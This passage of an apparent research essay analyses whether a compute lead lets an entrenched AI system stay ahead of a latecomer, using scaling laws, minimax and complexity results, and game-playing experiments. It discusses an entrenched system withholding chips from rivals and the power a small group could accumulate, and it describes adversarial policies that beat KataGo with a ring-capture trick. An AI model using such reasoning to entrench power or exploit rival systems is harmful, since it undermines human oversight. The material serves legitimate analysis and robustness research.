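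According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained on at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. That prediction extrapolated over four orders of magnitude, while the error example needs almost 20. Researchers are still revising the Chinchilla law. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version with one more exponent, and at the compute of today's largest models, its recommended ratio of training data to model size differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100. The predictions of a formula and its successor can therefore become very different as compute grows.

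The example also assumes that steps are independent and that nobody corrects mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumptions in deriving the formula for task length, and describes the result as illustrative. In its experiments, language models keeping a running total became less accurate as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided that effect.

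Researchers disagree about whether an AI agent's risk of failure stays constant or falls during a long task. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the agent faces a constant risk for each minute the task would take a person, so doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. He later accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk falls as the task continues.

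*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data aren't enough to conclude that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. Tasks differ in difficulty, and the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones, so the average risk can appear to fall even if the risk within each task is constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same tasks give some evidence that the risk within each task rises, but only under assumptions that Zhao says the data cannot verify.

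How risk changes during a task has more effect on the length of task an AI can complete than on its success rate at a given length. If a tenfold lead divides the risk by 1.43 at every point in a task, the success rates for a 1,000-step plan that the rival completes 37% of the time are the same as under constant risk. But the longest plan that succeeds half the time changes. Under constant risk, the rival can manage plans 1.43 times as long as the latecomer's. If risk falls at the rate Hamilton estimated, the ratio is about 1.8, and if accumulated risk grows with the square of a task's length, it is only 1.2.

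### What the two papers conclude about policy

Gundlach and colleagues expect a "governance window", a period in which only a few large organisations have the most capable models. Regulators could focus on those organisations, and trustworthy ones could use the time to develop safety procedures. A small group could also use it to accumulate power. After the window closes, limits on compute would be less effective. US and EU rules focus on models trained with more than 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP respectively, and a poorly funded developer could eventually match today's best models while staying below such a limit. Governments would then need far more monitoring, or would have to regulate data, algorithms and research findings.

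*Two AI Metrics Diverged* argues that these conclusions depend on how capability is measured. If the measure that matters is bounded, export controls on chips only delay a rival. If it is unbounded, they can hold the rival back permanently, and those who own the most compute can entrench their advantage. Some dangerous capabilities, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, do most of their harm once a model crosses a threshold, which many developers would eventually reach. But the number of targets an attacker can hit at once may be unbounded.

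An entrenched system that kept chips from its rivals would be enforcing its own compute controls. As long as a latecomer's effective compute kept growing, these controls would only delay its catching up on bounded capabilities. If the latecomer reached the technology ceiling with its hardware still restricted, the delay would become permanent.

### Contests in which only rank counts

Fogelson and colleagues explain that the framework can't represent rewards that depend only on who performs best, such as a contract that goes to the top-scoring model, and these are the contests that matter most here. A meek or mighty measure is a function of one developer's compute, so it can't capture a ranking, which depends on everyone's. Even on a measure that converges, the stronger side might win every time because it is still slightly ahead. If chance affects the result, win rates or Elo ratings can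 describe the contest, and the size of the lead matters again.

The error example shows how heavily the outcome depends on the rules. Suppose two sides in equal positions act step by step, and the first to make a mistake loses. The latecomer, with a tenth of its rival's compute, makes 1.43 errors for each one the rival makes, so it errs first 59% of the time (1.43/2.43). Making errors a thousand times rarer on both sides doesn't change this figure, but it lengthens the average contest from about 400 steps to about 400,000. The rival wins 74% of the time with a thousandfold compute lead and 89% with a millionfold lead.

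If the contest instead ends after 1,000 steps and errors occur at the lower rate, more than 99.7% of contests finish without a mistake by either side, so nearly all are draws. The lead therefore lasts in an open-ended contest and fades in one with a fixed end, even though each side's abilities are the same in both.

This calculation probably understates how much compute helps against an opponent. It equates a tenfold lead with about 62 Elo points, while chess programs have historically gained about 242 points for each tenfold increase in compute. One reason for the gap is that the example treats mistakes as accidents, but an opponent can provoke them. Gundlach and colleagues make this exception to their own argument. A competitor has an incentive to look for situations that its opponent handles badly, so a tiny difference in average loss could hide a large difference in ability. They add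 that a compute lead might matter less again as both sides approach perfect play.

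## Game theory and complexity theory: whether more thinking always helps

An opponent that looks for mistakes gains nothing against a player who makes none. Game theory shows that perfect play is possible in some contests, and complexity theory estimates how much compute it takes.

### Strategies that no opponent can exploit

A rock-paper-scissors player with a habit, such as always playing rock, loses to an opponent who notices it. But any opponent, whether a child or a superintelligence, will on average win a third of the rounds, lose a third and draw a third if the player picks each move with probability 1/3, using a random device that the opponent can't observe or predict.

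John von Neumann proved in 1928 that strategies like this exist for a large class of games. His minimax theorem covers any game in which two players choose from finite lists of options and one player's gain is always the other's loss. Game theorists call such games zero-sum. Let A be the table of payoffs to the first player, and let p and q be the probabilities with which the two players choose their options. Then

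max_p min_q (pᵀAq) = min_q max_p (pᵀAq) = V

The left side is the highest average payoff that the first player can guarantee itself. The middle is the lowest average to which the second player can hold the first. The two are always equal, and V is the value of the game. The first player can announce the probabilities of its optimal mix in advance and still average at least V, as long as it keeps each actual choice secret.

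A game's value can favour one side. Suppose a latecomer owns one site worth 3 units and another worth 1, and can guard only one at a time. Each round, the entrenched system attacks one site and takes its worth if the latecomer isn't guarding it. The table shows the latecomer's loss.

| | Rival attacks the larger site | Rival attacks the smaller site |
|---|---|---|
| Latecomer guards the larger site | 0 | 1 |
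| Latecomer guards the smaller site | 3 | 0 |

The latecomer does best by guarding the larger site at random three-quarters of the time. It then loses an average of 0.75 units a round whichever site the rival attacks, and no amount of intelligence lets the rival take more. If the rival could foresee every choice, the latecomer would do best to guard the larger site every time and lose 1 unit a round. Perfect foresight is worth only 0.25 units a round to the rival. The latecomer loses the other 0.75 because it has only one guard, and a second would cut the loss to zero. Foresight is worth far more in rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses every round.

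The guarantee holds only for two players with strictly opposed interests who both know the rules. A player must also be able to compute its optimal mix, and usually it can't. As *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) explains, linear programming can solve a zero-sum game from its full payoff table in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. But the table is often impossibly large. A complete plan for five rounds of rock-paper-scissors needs a move for each of the 121 possible sequences of earlier opposing moves, so there are 3^121 plans, or more than 10^57. Mixing evenly in every round is still optimal in rock-paper-scissors, but most games have no such shortcut.

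### Why perfect play is usually out of reach

Both players in chess can see the whole position, so perfect play doesn't require randomizing moves. A player could play perfectly by searching every line to the end of the game. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) notes that nobody can do this in practice. He thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. Any fixed finite game has a task ceiling, but reaching it may take more compute than anyone could ever have.

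Complexity theorists study how the compute a problem needs grows with its size. Ordinary chess has a fixed size, so they consider chess on n-by-n boards. In 1981 they proved that computing a perfect strategy for this game takes time that grows exponentially with n. In Hex, two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex on boards of any size is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that problems as hard as this need more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

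Hex can have a winning strategy that nobody is able to find. The game can't end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts. So the first player must have the winning strategy, but this argument doesn't show what it is.

*Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (2019) describes a game in which limited compute changes the winner. The first player designs a circuit that outputs 0 or 1 for any input. The second player wins if it can name an input that makes the circuit output 1. If it can't, the first player must name one to win. With unlimited compute, the second player always wins, because it can find such an input if one exists, and if none exists, the first player can't name one either. But the first player can use a one-way function, which is easy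 to compute and very hard to reverse. It picks a secret input, computes the function's result, and builds a circuit that outputs 1 only for inputs that give that result. A second player with limited time will almost certainly fail to find one, so the first player wins by naming its secret input.

Encryption favours the weaker side if one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. Suppose the best attack on a secret key is to try every possibility. Adding 10 bits to the key multiplies the attacker's work by 1,024 and adds almost no work for the owner, so a latecomer could cancel a rival's thousandfold lead in compute. The defence is also safer once both sides reach the technology ceiling, because the rival can't then have a better attack that the latecomer hasn't discovered.

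### More time solves more problems

The time hierarchy theorem, proved in 1965, shows that a computer given enough extra computing time can solve strictly more problems. It applies whenever one time limit grows faster than another by slightly more than a logarithmic factor. For example, a computer allowed n³ steps on an input of length n can solve problems that no computer can solve in n² steps. However able a mind is, there are problems it could solve only with more compute. By this standard there is no general intelligence ceiling, although a finite universe limits how much compute anyone could use.

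The theorem is weaker evidence that more compute gives an advantage than it may seem. Its proof relies on an artificial problem, which asks roughly whether a program will reject its own text within the time limit. The theorem also compares rates of growth, whereas the lead considered here is a fixed multiple. How much a fixed lead helps depends on how quickly the problem gets harder.

| Steps needed for a problem of size n | What a thousandfold compute lead adds |
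|---|---|
| n | Problems 1,000 times larger |
| n³ | Problems 10 times larger |
| 2^n | About 10 more units of size |
| 10^n, as when looking n plies ahead with ten options at each | 3 more plies |

On the hardest problems, the leader always keeps an advantage, but it can solve only slightly larger problems than its rival. That difference can still be decisive. The older estimate for chess programs is that each extra ply of search adds about 200 Elo points. At that rate, searching three plies deeper would win about 97% of the points.

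Hardness results also describe the worst case. Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often perform well with far less compute than the worst case requires. So a proof that perfect chess is intractable doesn't show how much a good player would gain from thinking longer.

### How large a machine must be to outguess a smaller one

A separate line of research examines how much more complex a player has to be to exploit a simpler one. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) studies players that use finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. For example, a machine with two states can play rock until its opponent plays paper, and then play scissors forever. Two automata repeat a simple zero-sum game endlessly, and each side's score is its average payoff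 per round. Each player may choose its automaton at random.

Let the smaller machine have n states and the larger one Q(n). Ben-Porath proved that if ln Q(n) / n approaches zero as n grows, the average payoff approaches V, the value of the game played once. The larger machine's advantage therefore disappears as n grows unless it is exponentially larger. Even n^1,000 states are too few to preserve the advantage.

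A large enough machine does win. The fuller working paper, Ben-Porath (1991), shows that beyond about e^(c·n·ln n) states, where c is a constant, the larger machine does as well as if it knew every move in advance. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found the threshold for this complete foresight, which is about 2^n states in matching pennies, a game where each player shows heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. At 1.999^n states the larger machine already wins nearly every round. The outcome at much smaller exponential sizes is only partly understood.

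The smaller player can defend itself by drawing n random moves from its optimal mix and repeating that sequence for ever. A rival with too few states can't keep track of which sequence it is facing. An exponentially larger rival can store a plan for every possible opponent, play until the moves reveal which one it faces, and then make the best reply each time.

These results protect a latecomer less than they seem to, because counting states exaggerates the lead that a rival needs. Memorising any list of 1,000 coin flips takes 2^1,000 states, but a computer with only 1,000 bits (125 bytes) of memory has that many. The rival therefore needs roughly as much memory as the list takes up, and an entrenched system with a thousand times the latecomer's memory would have more than enough. The latecomer is vulnerable because it uses randomness only once, before play starts. A player that draws fresh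 random numbers each round needs no memory to be unpredictable, and the minimax theorem protects it against a rival of any size.

Ben-Porath also assumes that a player can consider every strategy its machine could carry out, so his theorem doesn't cover how extra compute helps a player find a good one. *Computational Asymmetry in Strategic Bayesian Networks* (2012) constructs a game in which the computationally stronger player can guarantee itself an advantage, but calls the players' limits contrived and doesn't establish the size of the advantage.

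### Is there a greatest possible intelligence?

Hutter asks whether intelligence has a maximum. The score he developed with Legg runs from 0 to 1, so at face value intelligence is bounded. Real machines could keep getting closer to the top score, held by an idealised agent called AIXI, without ever reaching it, just as chess players could keep getting closer to perfect play.

Hutter argues that minds at such a limit on intelligence could still differ in speed and in the information available to them. The benefit of speed is also limited. An agent that thinks faster than its surroundings change gets less new information per thought, and there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information.

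Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, even a tiny lead in intelligence might decide which ones survive or gain power, much as a split second decides a race, though he admits the analogy is weak. He also expects competition for resources to produce agents that approximate AIXI as closely as their compute allows. In that world, the latecomer's disadvantage would be its smaller share of compute.

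The theoretical maximum also depends on the choice of programming language. Its definition gives simpler worlds more weight, and it measures a world's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, which varies between languages. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often ignore this choice because translating between two languages adds only a fixed amount to a program's length, but that it could matter in practice.

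For an agent that acts, the choice of language can matter a great deal. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a language that makes AIXI give great weight to a world where any departure from a certain policy brings zero reward forever. AIXI follows that policy unless it already expects very little reward from it, so it never learns that departing carries no such penalty. Leike and Hutter also showed that changing the language used for scoring can bring almost any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and AIXI's arbitrarily close to the minimum.

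These languages are contrived, but Leike and Hutter know of no agreed way to choose a natural one. So "the most intelligent possible agent" has no definite meaning until someone decides which worlds count as simple. A maximum defined this way can't show that two real minds would eventually perform equally well in a particular contest.

### Predicting an opponent that is predicting you

AIXI has another gap that matters in a contest between two rivals. It considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable, so, as Genewein and colleagues explain, it can't consider a world that contains another AIXI. Ord includes intractable predictions about other agents among the limits that even an optimal reasoner may face.

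The difficulty is partly logical. If both players in matching pennies predicted each other correctly and played to win, the coins would have to both match and differ. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the same problem in rock-paper-scissors to the liar paradox. If each player tries to simulate the other, the simulations never end, because each contains a copy of the other.

Some limits on prediction are logical, so more compute doesn't remove them. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) proves that no device can predict everything correctly, even one more powerful than any ordinary computer, and that this limit doesn't come from chaos, the speed of light or quantum mechanics. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) says that a device infers something if, for any yes-or-no question about that thing, the device can be set up to answer correctly. It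 shows that two devices can't both infer each other if the setting of one places no restriction on the setting of the other.

The second theorem rules out two systems perfectly predicting each other, but a larger system could still predict a smaller one. The first rules out being right about everything, but an entrenched system that guessed its rival's move 90% of the time would still have a large advantage.

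Equal minds can reason about each other consistently by using probabilities. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. Suppose a program uses the device to predict whether the program itself will output 1 more than half the time, then does the opposite of the answer. A fixed answer of yes or no would be wrong. The device instead answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and there is no contradiction.

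Reflective oracles also help with the grain of truth problem, which is to give each player beliefs that assign some probability to what the other will really do. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) addresses it, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the solution to games whose rules the players don't know. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies similar tools to universal agents, so that each can treat the others as part of its world. But a computer can only approximate a reflective oracle more and more closely, without knowing how close it has come.

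When two minds are equal, then, each one's best forecast of the other may be a set of probabilities that longer thinking won't improve. A latecomer with less compute is worse off, because its rival might predict any choice it reaches by reasoning alone. The latecomer can hide its choice by randomising or by keeping its reasoning secret. In the guarding game, randomising denies the rival 0.25 units a round, but the rival still gets the other 0.75.

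### Many parties, new moves and hidden information

Most conflicts have more than two parties, and their interests are rarely strictly opposed. An entrenched system and a latecomer might both prefer a settlement to a war that would destroy most of what they were fighting over. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) shows how much of the minimax theorem fails to carry over to such cases. Theorists instead look for a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. There is evidence that no polynomial-time method can find even an approximate one in general. Zero-sum games with three players have the same difficulty, because any two-player game becomes zero-sum if a passive third player absorbs the difference.

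A game can also have several equilibria, so a strategy from one of them may guarantee a player nothing if the other players are following a different one. A player can always secure the minimax value of the game in which everyone else acts as a single opponent, though that value may be small. Ben-Porath extended his result to many players in this weaker form. If no machine is exponentially larger than the others, each player gets at least its minimax value in equilibrium.

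New moves are a greater threat to the minimax theorem's guarantee. An even mix of rock, paper and scissors loses to anyone who invents a fourth move that beats all three. Either side might discover such a move below the technology ceiling but not at it, so the theorem describes a late conflict between technologically mature sides better than an early one. Even then, there would be far too many ways to combine known technologies for either side to list them all.

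The minimax theorem applies to poker despite its hidden information, provided that both players know the odds of each hidden hand. In a real conflict, the side with more sensors would know more about the other's position. This changes the game and shifts its value towards the better-informed side, even if both play perfectly.

Averages also matter less when a contest happens only once. A latecomer that plays an optimal mixed strategy can guarantee itself a minimum chance of surviving a single decisive attack, but it gets no later rounds to recover from bad luck.

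The hardness results don't require any of the minimax theorem's conditions. They apply to any contest, with any number of parties, that can involve search problems of unlimited size. But they describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they can't be used to work out how much a thousandfold lead helps on a board of fixed size.

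## Experiments with game-playing AIs given unequal compute

Researchers can measure how much a compute advantage helps on a board of fixed size. They train the same program with different amounts of compute, have the versions play each other, and count the wins.

### Hex: what a tenfold lead wins

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, ran experiments with unequal compute in Hex. Hex has the same rules on any size of board, so he could vary the difficulty of the game as well as the compute. His players used AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through likely continuations, and the network then trains to imitate the better moves the search finds.

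Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He varied the compute by changing the number of layers, the number of neurons per layer and the length of the training run, and he saved 2,800 snapshots along the way. Each pair of snapshots for the same board size played 1,024 games, half with each colour, for a total of about 700 million games. Jones also tested the best snapshots against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and they did equally well.

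On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute stayed flat at the level of random play, then rose by about 500 Elo points with each tenfold increase in compute, and went flat again at perfect play. As a check, Jones also rated every snapshot against a single top player, and the gain was 600 points per tenfold increase.

By the Elo formula, a slope of 500 means that a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins about 70% of games. A player with ten times the compute wins about 95%, and one with a hundred times wins more than 99%.

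Jones rounds the first figure to two-thirds and notes that a much simpler game produces the same figure. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. Jones credits the idea to Paul Christiano and suggests that Hex might work in a similar way, with each side holding a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute, but he regards the match as a coincidence until other games show it too.

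The odds of winning the random-number game equal the compute ratio, so each tenfold increase in that ratio adds exactly 400 Elo points. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any task in which a player makes independent attempts and keeps the best one, whatever the distribution of scores, as long as ties don't occur. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* describes Elo in general as a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to its strength and one draw decides the game. Ten times the compute gives a player ten times as many tickets in the random-number game and about 18 times as many in Hex, at Jones's slope.

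### A ceiling that moves with the board

Jones's curves flatten at the task ceiling for Hex, which is perfect play. The compute needed to reach it rises about sevenfold each time the board grows by one row and one column.

The table shows what Jones's fit predicts for system A, which has ten times the compute that perfect 9×9 play requires, and system B, which has exactly enough. The rows above 9×9 are extrapolations, because 9×9 was the largest board he tested.

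| Board | Compute needed for perfect play (9×9 = 1) | A's rating below perfect play | B's rating below perfect play | A's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10×10 | 7 | 0 | 423 | 92% |
| 11×11 | 49 | 345 | 845 | 95% |
| 12×12 | 343 | 768 | 1,268 | 95% |

A's extra compute gives it no advantage at 9×9 but nearly its full advantage at 10×10. From 11×11 onwards, neither side plays perfectly and the gap stays at 500 points. On a very large board, though, the gap would disappear again, because the compute needed to play better than at random also rises with board size, and eventually neither side would have enough.

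Jones's results give some support for extrapolating. He fitted his curves to the smaller boards alone, and they predicted results on the larger ones with an error that shrank quickly as he added boards to the fit. But he tested only seven board sizes, and he warns that such smooth behaviour could be specific to Hex.

If real contests behave like this, the side with more compute benefits from making the contest more complicated, while its opponent should try to keep it simple. An entrenched system that could choose where and how to fight would have a reason to choose something like the larger board.

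Even at 9×9, A and B are level only because each of them moves first in half the games. The first player in Hex has a winning strategy, so once both players reach the ceiling of perfect play, whoever starts wins every time. Moving first matters far less in chess. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) had weakened versions of the chess engine Stockfish play against themselves, and White's expected score was 52 to 53%, assuming that draws were equally common in the two sets of openings tested. In a real conflict, an entrenched system presumably has an advantage like that of moving first, so the size of that advantage is as important as the effect of compute.

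### Trading training for thinking time

Jones also varied how much his players searched before each move. He found that a player with ten times as much training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of a single position. This surprised him because compute used during play had seemed much cheaper than training compute. He thinks the reason is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

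The trade works in the other direction too, so a latecomer can make up for less training by searching longer on each move. Suppose it has a tenth of its rival's hardware and trains for the same number of days. It then needs 15 times as much search per move, on hardware a tenth as fast, so each move takes 150 times as long. If it trains for ten times as many days instead, its network is as good as its rival's and it needs only ten times as long per move. Either way, it can match its rival only in a contest that allows the extra time.

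A larger network isn't always better when time is short. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, gave fully trained Connect Four players a fixed amount of compute per move. Ratings rose with network size until evaluating each position took so much compute that the player could search very few of them.

### Smaller gains in other games

In their main experiments, Neumann and Gros repeated Jones's approach on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each move and try to line up five pieces. They trained 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago, and repeated each training run six times from different random starting points. In both games, playing strength rose in proportion to compute to the power of 0.55, or about 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. This is less than half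 the slope in Hex.

They don't know why Hex is so different. The cause may be the game itself, or that Jones made his networks both deeper and wider as compute rose, while they changed only the width of theirs. They also warn that different training settings could change the figure. Still, the match between Connect Four and Pentago is striking, because a Connect Four player has at most 7 moves to choose from and a Pentago player can have up to 288.

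Other estimates give slopes much closer to 220 than to 500. Thompson and colleagues found 246 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute for Go programs since 1990, and 242 for chess. IBM's engineers used a figure of 200 when they planned the hardware for the chess computer Deep Blue. More recently, Braun varied only the amount of search done by a fixed chess network and measured about 81 points per doubling, or about 269 per tenfold increase, in the range from a few hundred to 1,600 positions per move.

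| Game and what varied | Elo points per tenfold compute | Expected score with 2 times the compute | With 10 times | With 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, training | 500 | 70% | 95% | 99.7% |
| Random-number game | 400 | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| Chess, search by one network | 269 | 61% | 82% | 96% |
| Go, historical programs | 246 | 60% | 80% | 94% |
| Chess, historical programs | 242 | 60% | 80% | 94% |
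| Connect Four and Pentago, training | 220 | 59% | 78% | 93% |

These rows are only roughly comparable because some count training compute and others count the compute used during play. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), which tested chess engines written by AI coding agents, notes that Elo ratings are meaningful only within the group of players that produced them, so a rating of 1,800 in one group is not equivalent to 1,800 in another.

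Still, even the lowest slope in the table makes a large lead nearly decisive. In Connect Four, a player with a thousandfold lead would score about 98% if both players were below the ceiling, compared with 74% in the earlier calculation from language-model errors.

Elo can also rise linearly with the logarithm of compute outside two-player games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) compared agents that each play alone by counting the higher scorer as the winner of an imaginary match, and fitted the same kind of line to the resulting ratings. Neumann and Gros estimate from another group's results that the strength of simulated humanoid footballers grew roughly as the square root of the amount of training data.

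Better software can make up for an enormous shortage of hardware. Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million chess positions a second. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have reached Kasparov's level. In their own data, differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in the strength of chess programs but only 49% in Go, where other factors, such as a new search method in 2006, mattered more. At the technology ceiling, a latecomer could not catch up this way, because there would be no better software left to find.

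### When bigger networks play worse

Extra compute doesn't always make a game-playing AI stronger. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), larger networks played better at checkers and Oware, a seed-capturing game, up to a certain size, then got worse. The decline didn't come from reaching perfect play, because Oware agents trained with different settings earned higher ratings.

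The likely cause is that players of these games remove pieces until the board is almost empty, so the same few endings recur and make up a large share of the most common positions. The largest Oware networks became more accurate on these endings but lost much of the accuracy they had gained earlier in training on openings, where a good choice matters most. Neumann and Gros hypothesize that this happens because the value of an ending stays fixed, while the value of an opening keeps changing as the players improve. They found the pattern harder to trace in checkers.

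A side with more compute can avoid the problem by using the smaller network, so extra compute never has to make it weaker. But the extra compute is wasted until someone finds a better way to train. This limit comes from the training method, so it would presumably disappear at the technology ceiling. Someone who sees only the flat or falling curve could easily mistake it for an intelligence ceiling.

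### Solved games and drawn games

Checkers has a known ceiling. In 2007, after computing on and off since 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. A player that follows their solution can't lose, however much compute its opponent has.

Michael Bowling and his colleagues at the same university did nearly the same in 2015 for heads-up limit hold'em, a form of poker in which two players bet fixed amounts and can't see each other's cards. They measured success by exploitability, the average amount a perfect opponent could win from a strategy. Their strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each game. Even a person who played perfectly against it for a lifetime couldn't be confident of coming out ahead.

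The same work found that the dealer, who has a positional advantage, wins about 88 thousandths of a big blind per game when both sides play well. That is about 90 times what a perfect opponent could gain by superior skill. Players take turns as dealer, which cancels the advantage, but nothing would cancel an entrenched system's advantage over a latecomer.

Connect Four is also solved, so Neumann and Gros could check that their agents' ratings flattened because the agents were approaching perfect play. Their largest agents came within 10 Elo points of a program that plays perfectly. For Pentago, they used a near-perfect opponent that took its early moves from a 4-terabyte database of solved positions, and the ratings flattened too.

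Nobody has solved chess, and the signs that engines are close to its ceiling are mostly indirect. One sign would be a rising share of draws. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* found that draws in Stockfish games rose from 1.1% at the weakest setting to 16.2% at the strongest, but a rerun on different hardware with a newly written program didn't reproduce this pattern. The engines were also deliberately weakened to far below top strength.

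A high draw rate limits how much an engine can gain from a compute advantage. If 90% of games are draws and the stronger engine wins all the rest, it scores 55%, a gap of only 35 Elo points. The gap can't grow unless the stronger engine starts winning some of the games it now draws.

Human chess may show what happens when all players get the same improved tool. Stockfish 12, a free engine that runs on ordinary laptops, came out in September 2020 and was about 130 Elo points stronger than the previous version. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) reports that the monthly share of draws in classical games between people then exceeded its pre-pandemic high in 36 of the next 38 months. One possible explanation is that players with access to the same analysis had fewer weaknesses to attack. But the researchers couldn't see who used the engine or separate its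 effect from other lasting changes in how people prepared or played during the pandemic.

### Weak opponents that beat superhuman programs

Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Go programs have badly violated this assumption. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an opponent only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent could also run KataGo's network on positions to predict its moves.

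The resulting player, which the researchers call an adversary, was trained with 14% as much compute as KataGo. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays Go poorly, and amateurs beat it.

Searching more helped KataGo, though not enough. The adversary examined 600 positions a move throughout.

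| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's share of wins | Number of games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

In the bottom row, KataGo takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer and searches more than 16,000 times as much as the adversary. In Elo terms, the adversary's lead fell from about 620 points to about 160, so each tenfold increase in search gained KataGo roughly 135 points. That is about half the gain from search that Braun measured in ordinary chess, although the two lower rows are based on few games. The adversary gained nothing by searching more itself.

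People can also use the trick. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and beat a top KataGo program in more than 90% of games. The researcher also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, though a professional given that advantage would normally beat anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the trick was under way. After this training, the original adversary won none of 50 games against one updated version. The researchers then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version when that version searched 4,096 positions a move.

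In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses against the weakness. They used KataGo's own patched versions, a defender that took turns training against an attacker for nine rounds, and a new program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. New attackers beat all three.

| Defender | New attacker | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's | Attacker's wins | Positions the defender examined per move |
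|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Persuades it to give away two stones | 6% | 91% | 512 |
| After nine rounds | The attacker from the last round | 26% | 42% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Trained from an early version of the original adversary | Under 5% | 81% | 512 |

KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring of stones, which a human novice can learn to avoid after a short explanation. The defender learned to beat every attack it trained against, but this didn't carry over to slightly different ones. Deeper search did make attacks take more compute to train. When the defender searched four times as many positions, one attacker needed slightly more than four times the training compute.

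These results would help a latecomer only under particular conditions. The attacker needed a copy of its target to query, and the target had to stay the same through a very large number of practice games. A latecomer might obtain a copy of its rival's model, but the rival could change its own model. The entrenched system could also use this method against the latecomer, and with far more compute it could search for weaknesses in more places. The results weaken the idea that the stronger side must win, but they don't show that the weaker side gains on balance.

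It is unclear whether such blind spots would survive at the technology ceiling. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes them, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore certain positions. Wang and colleagues list methods that might avoid this, including training against a varied population of opponents, which would take more compute. Only perfect play would remove every weakness, and it is out of reach in Go, but the remaining weaknesses might become too compute-intensive to find.

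### Starting with less

Nearly all of these experiments give both players the same pieces. Odds chess, in which one side begins without some of its pieces, is closer to the latecomer's situation. *Search-contempt* (2025) studied engines that start without a queen. With ordinary search, an engine's win rate against a fixed opponent rose to 35% when it searched 800 positions a move, then fell to 25% as it searched further.

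Ordinary search assumes the opponent will reply well, but a player who is a queen down loses against good replies, so it needs positions where the opponent is likely to make a mistake. Past a certain search depth, the engine's style began to resemble that of engines built for even games. A modified search designed to find such positions, using similar compute, won 58% of games when searching 800 positions a move. The same change added about 150 Elo points to a family of odds-playing programs in online games against people.

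A latecomer may therefore gain more from a good model of its opponent's mistakes than from deeper thought. This works less well against an opponent that makes few mistakes, and an entrenched superintelligence would probably make very few that a weaker system could foresee.

### What games leave out

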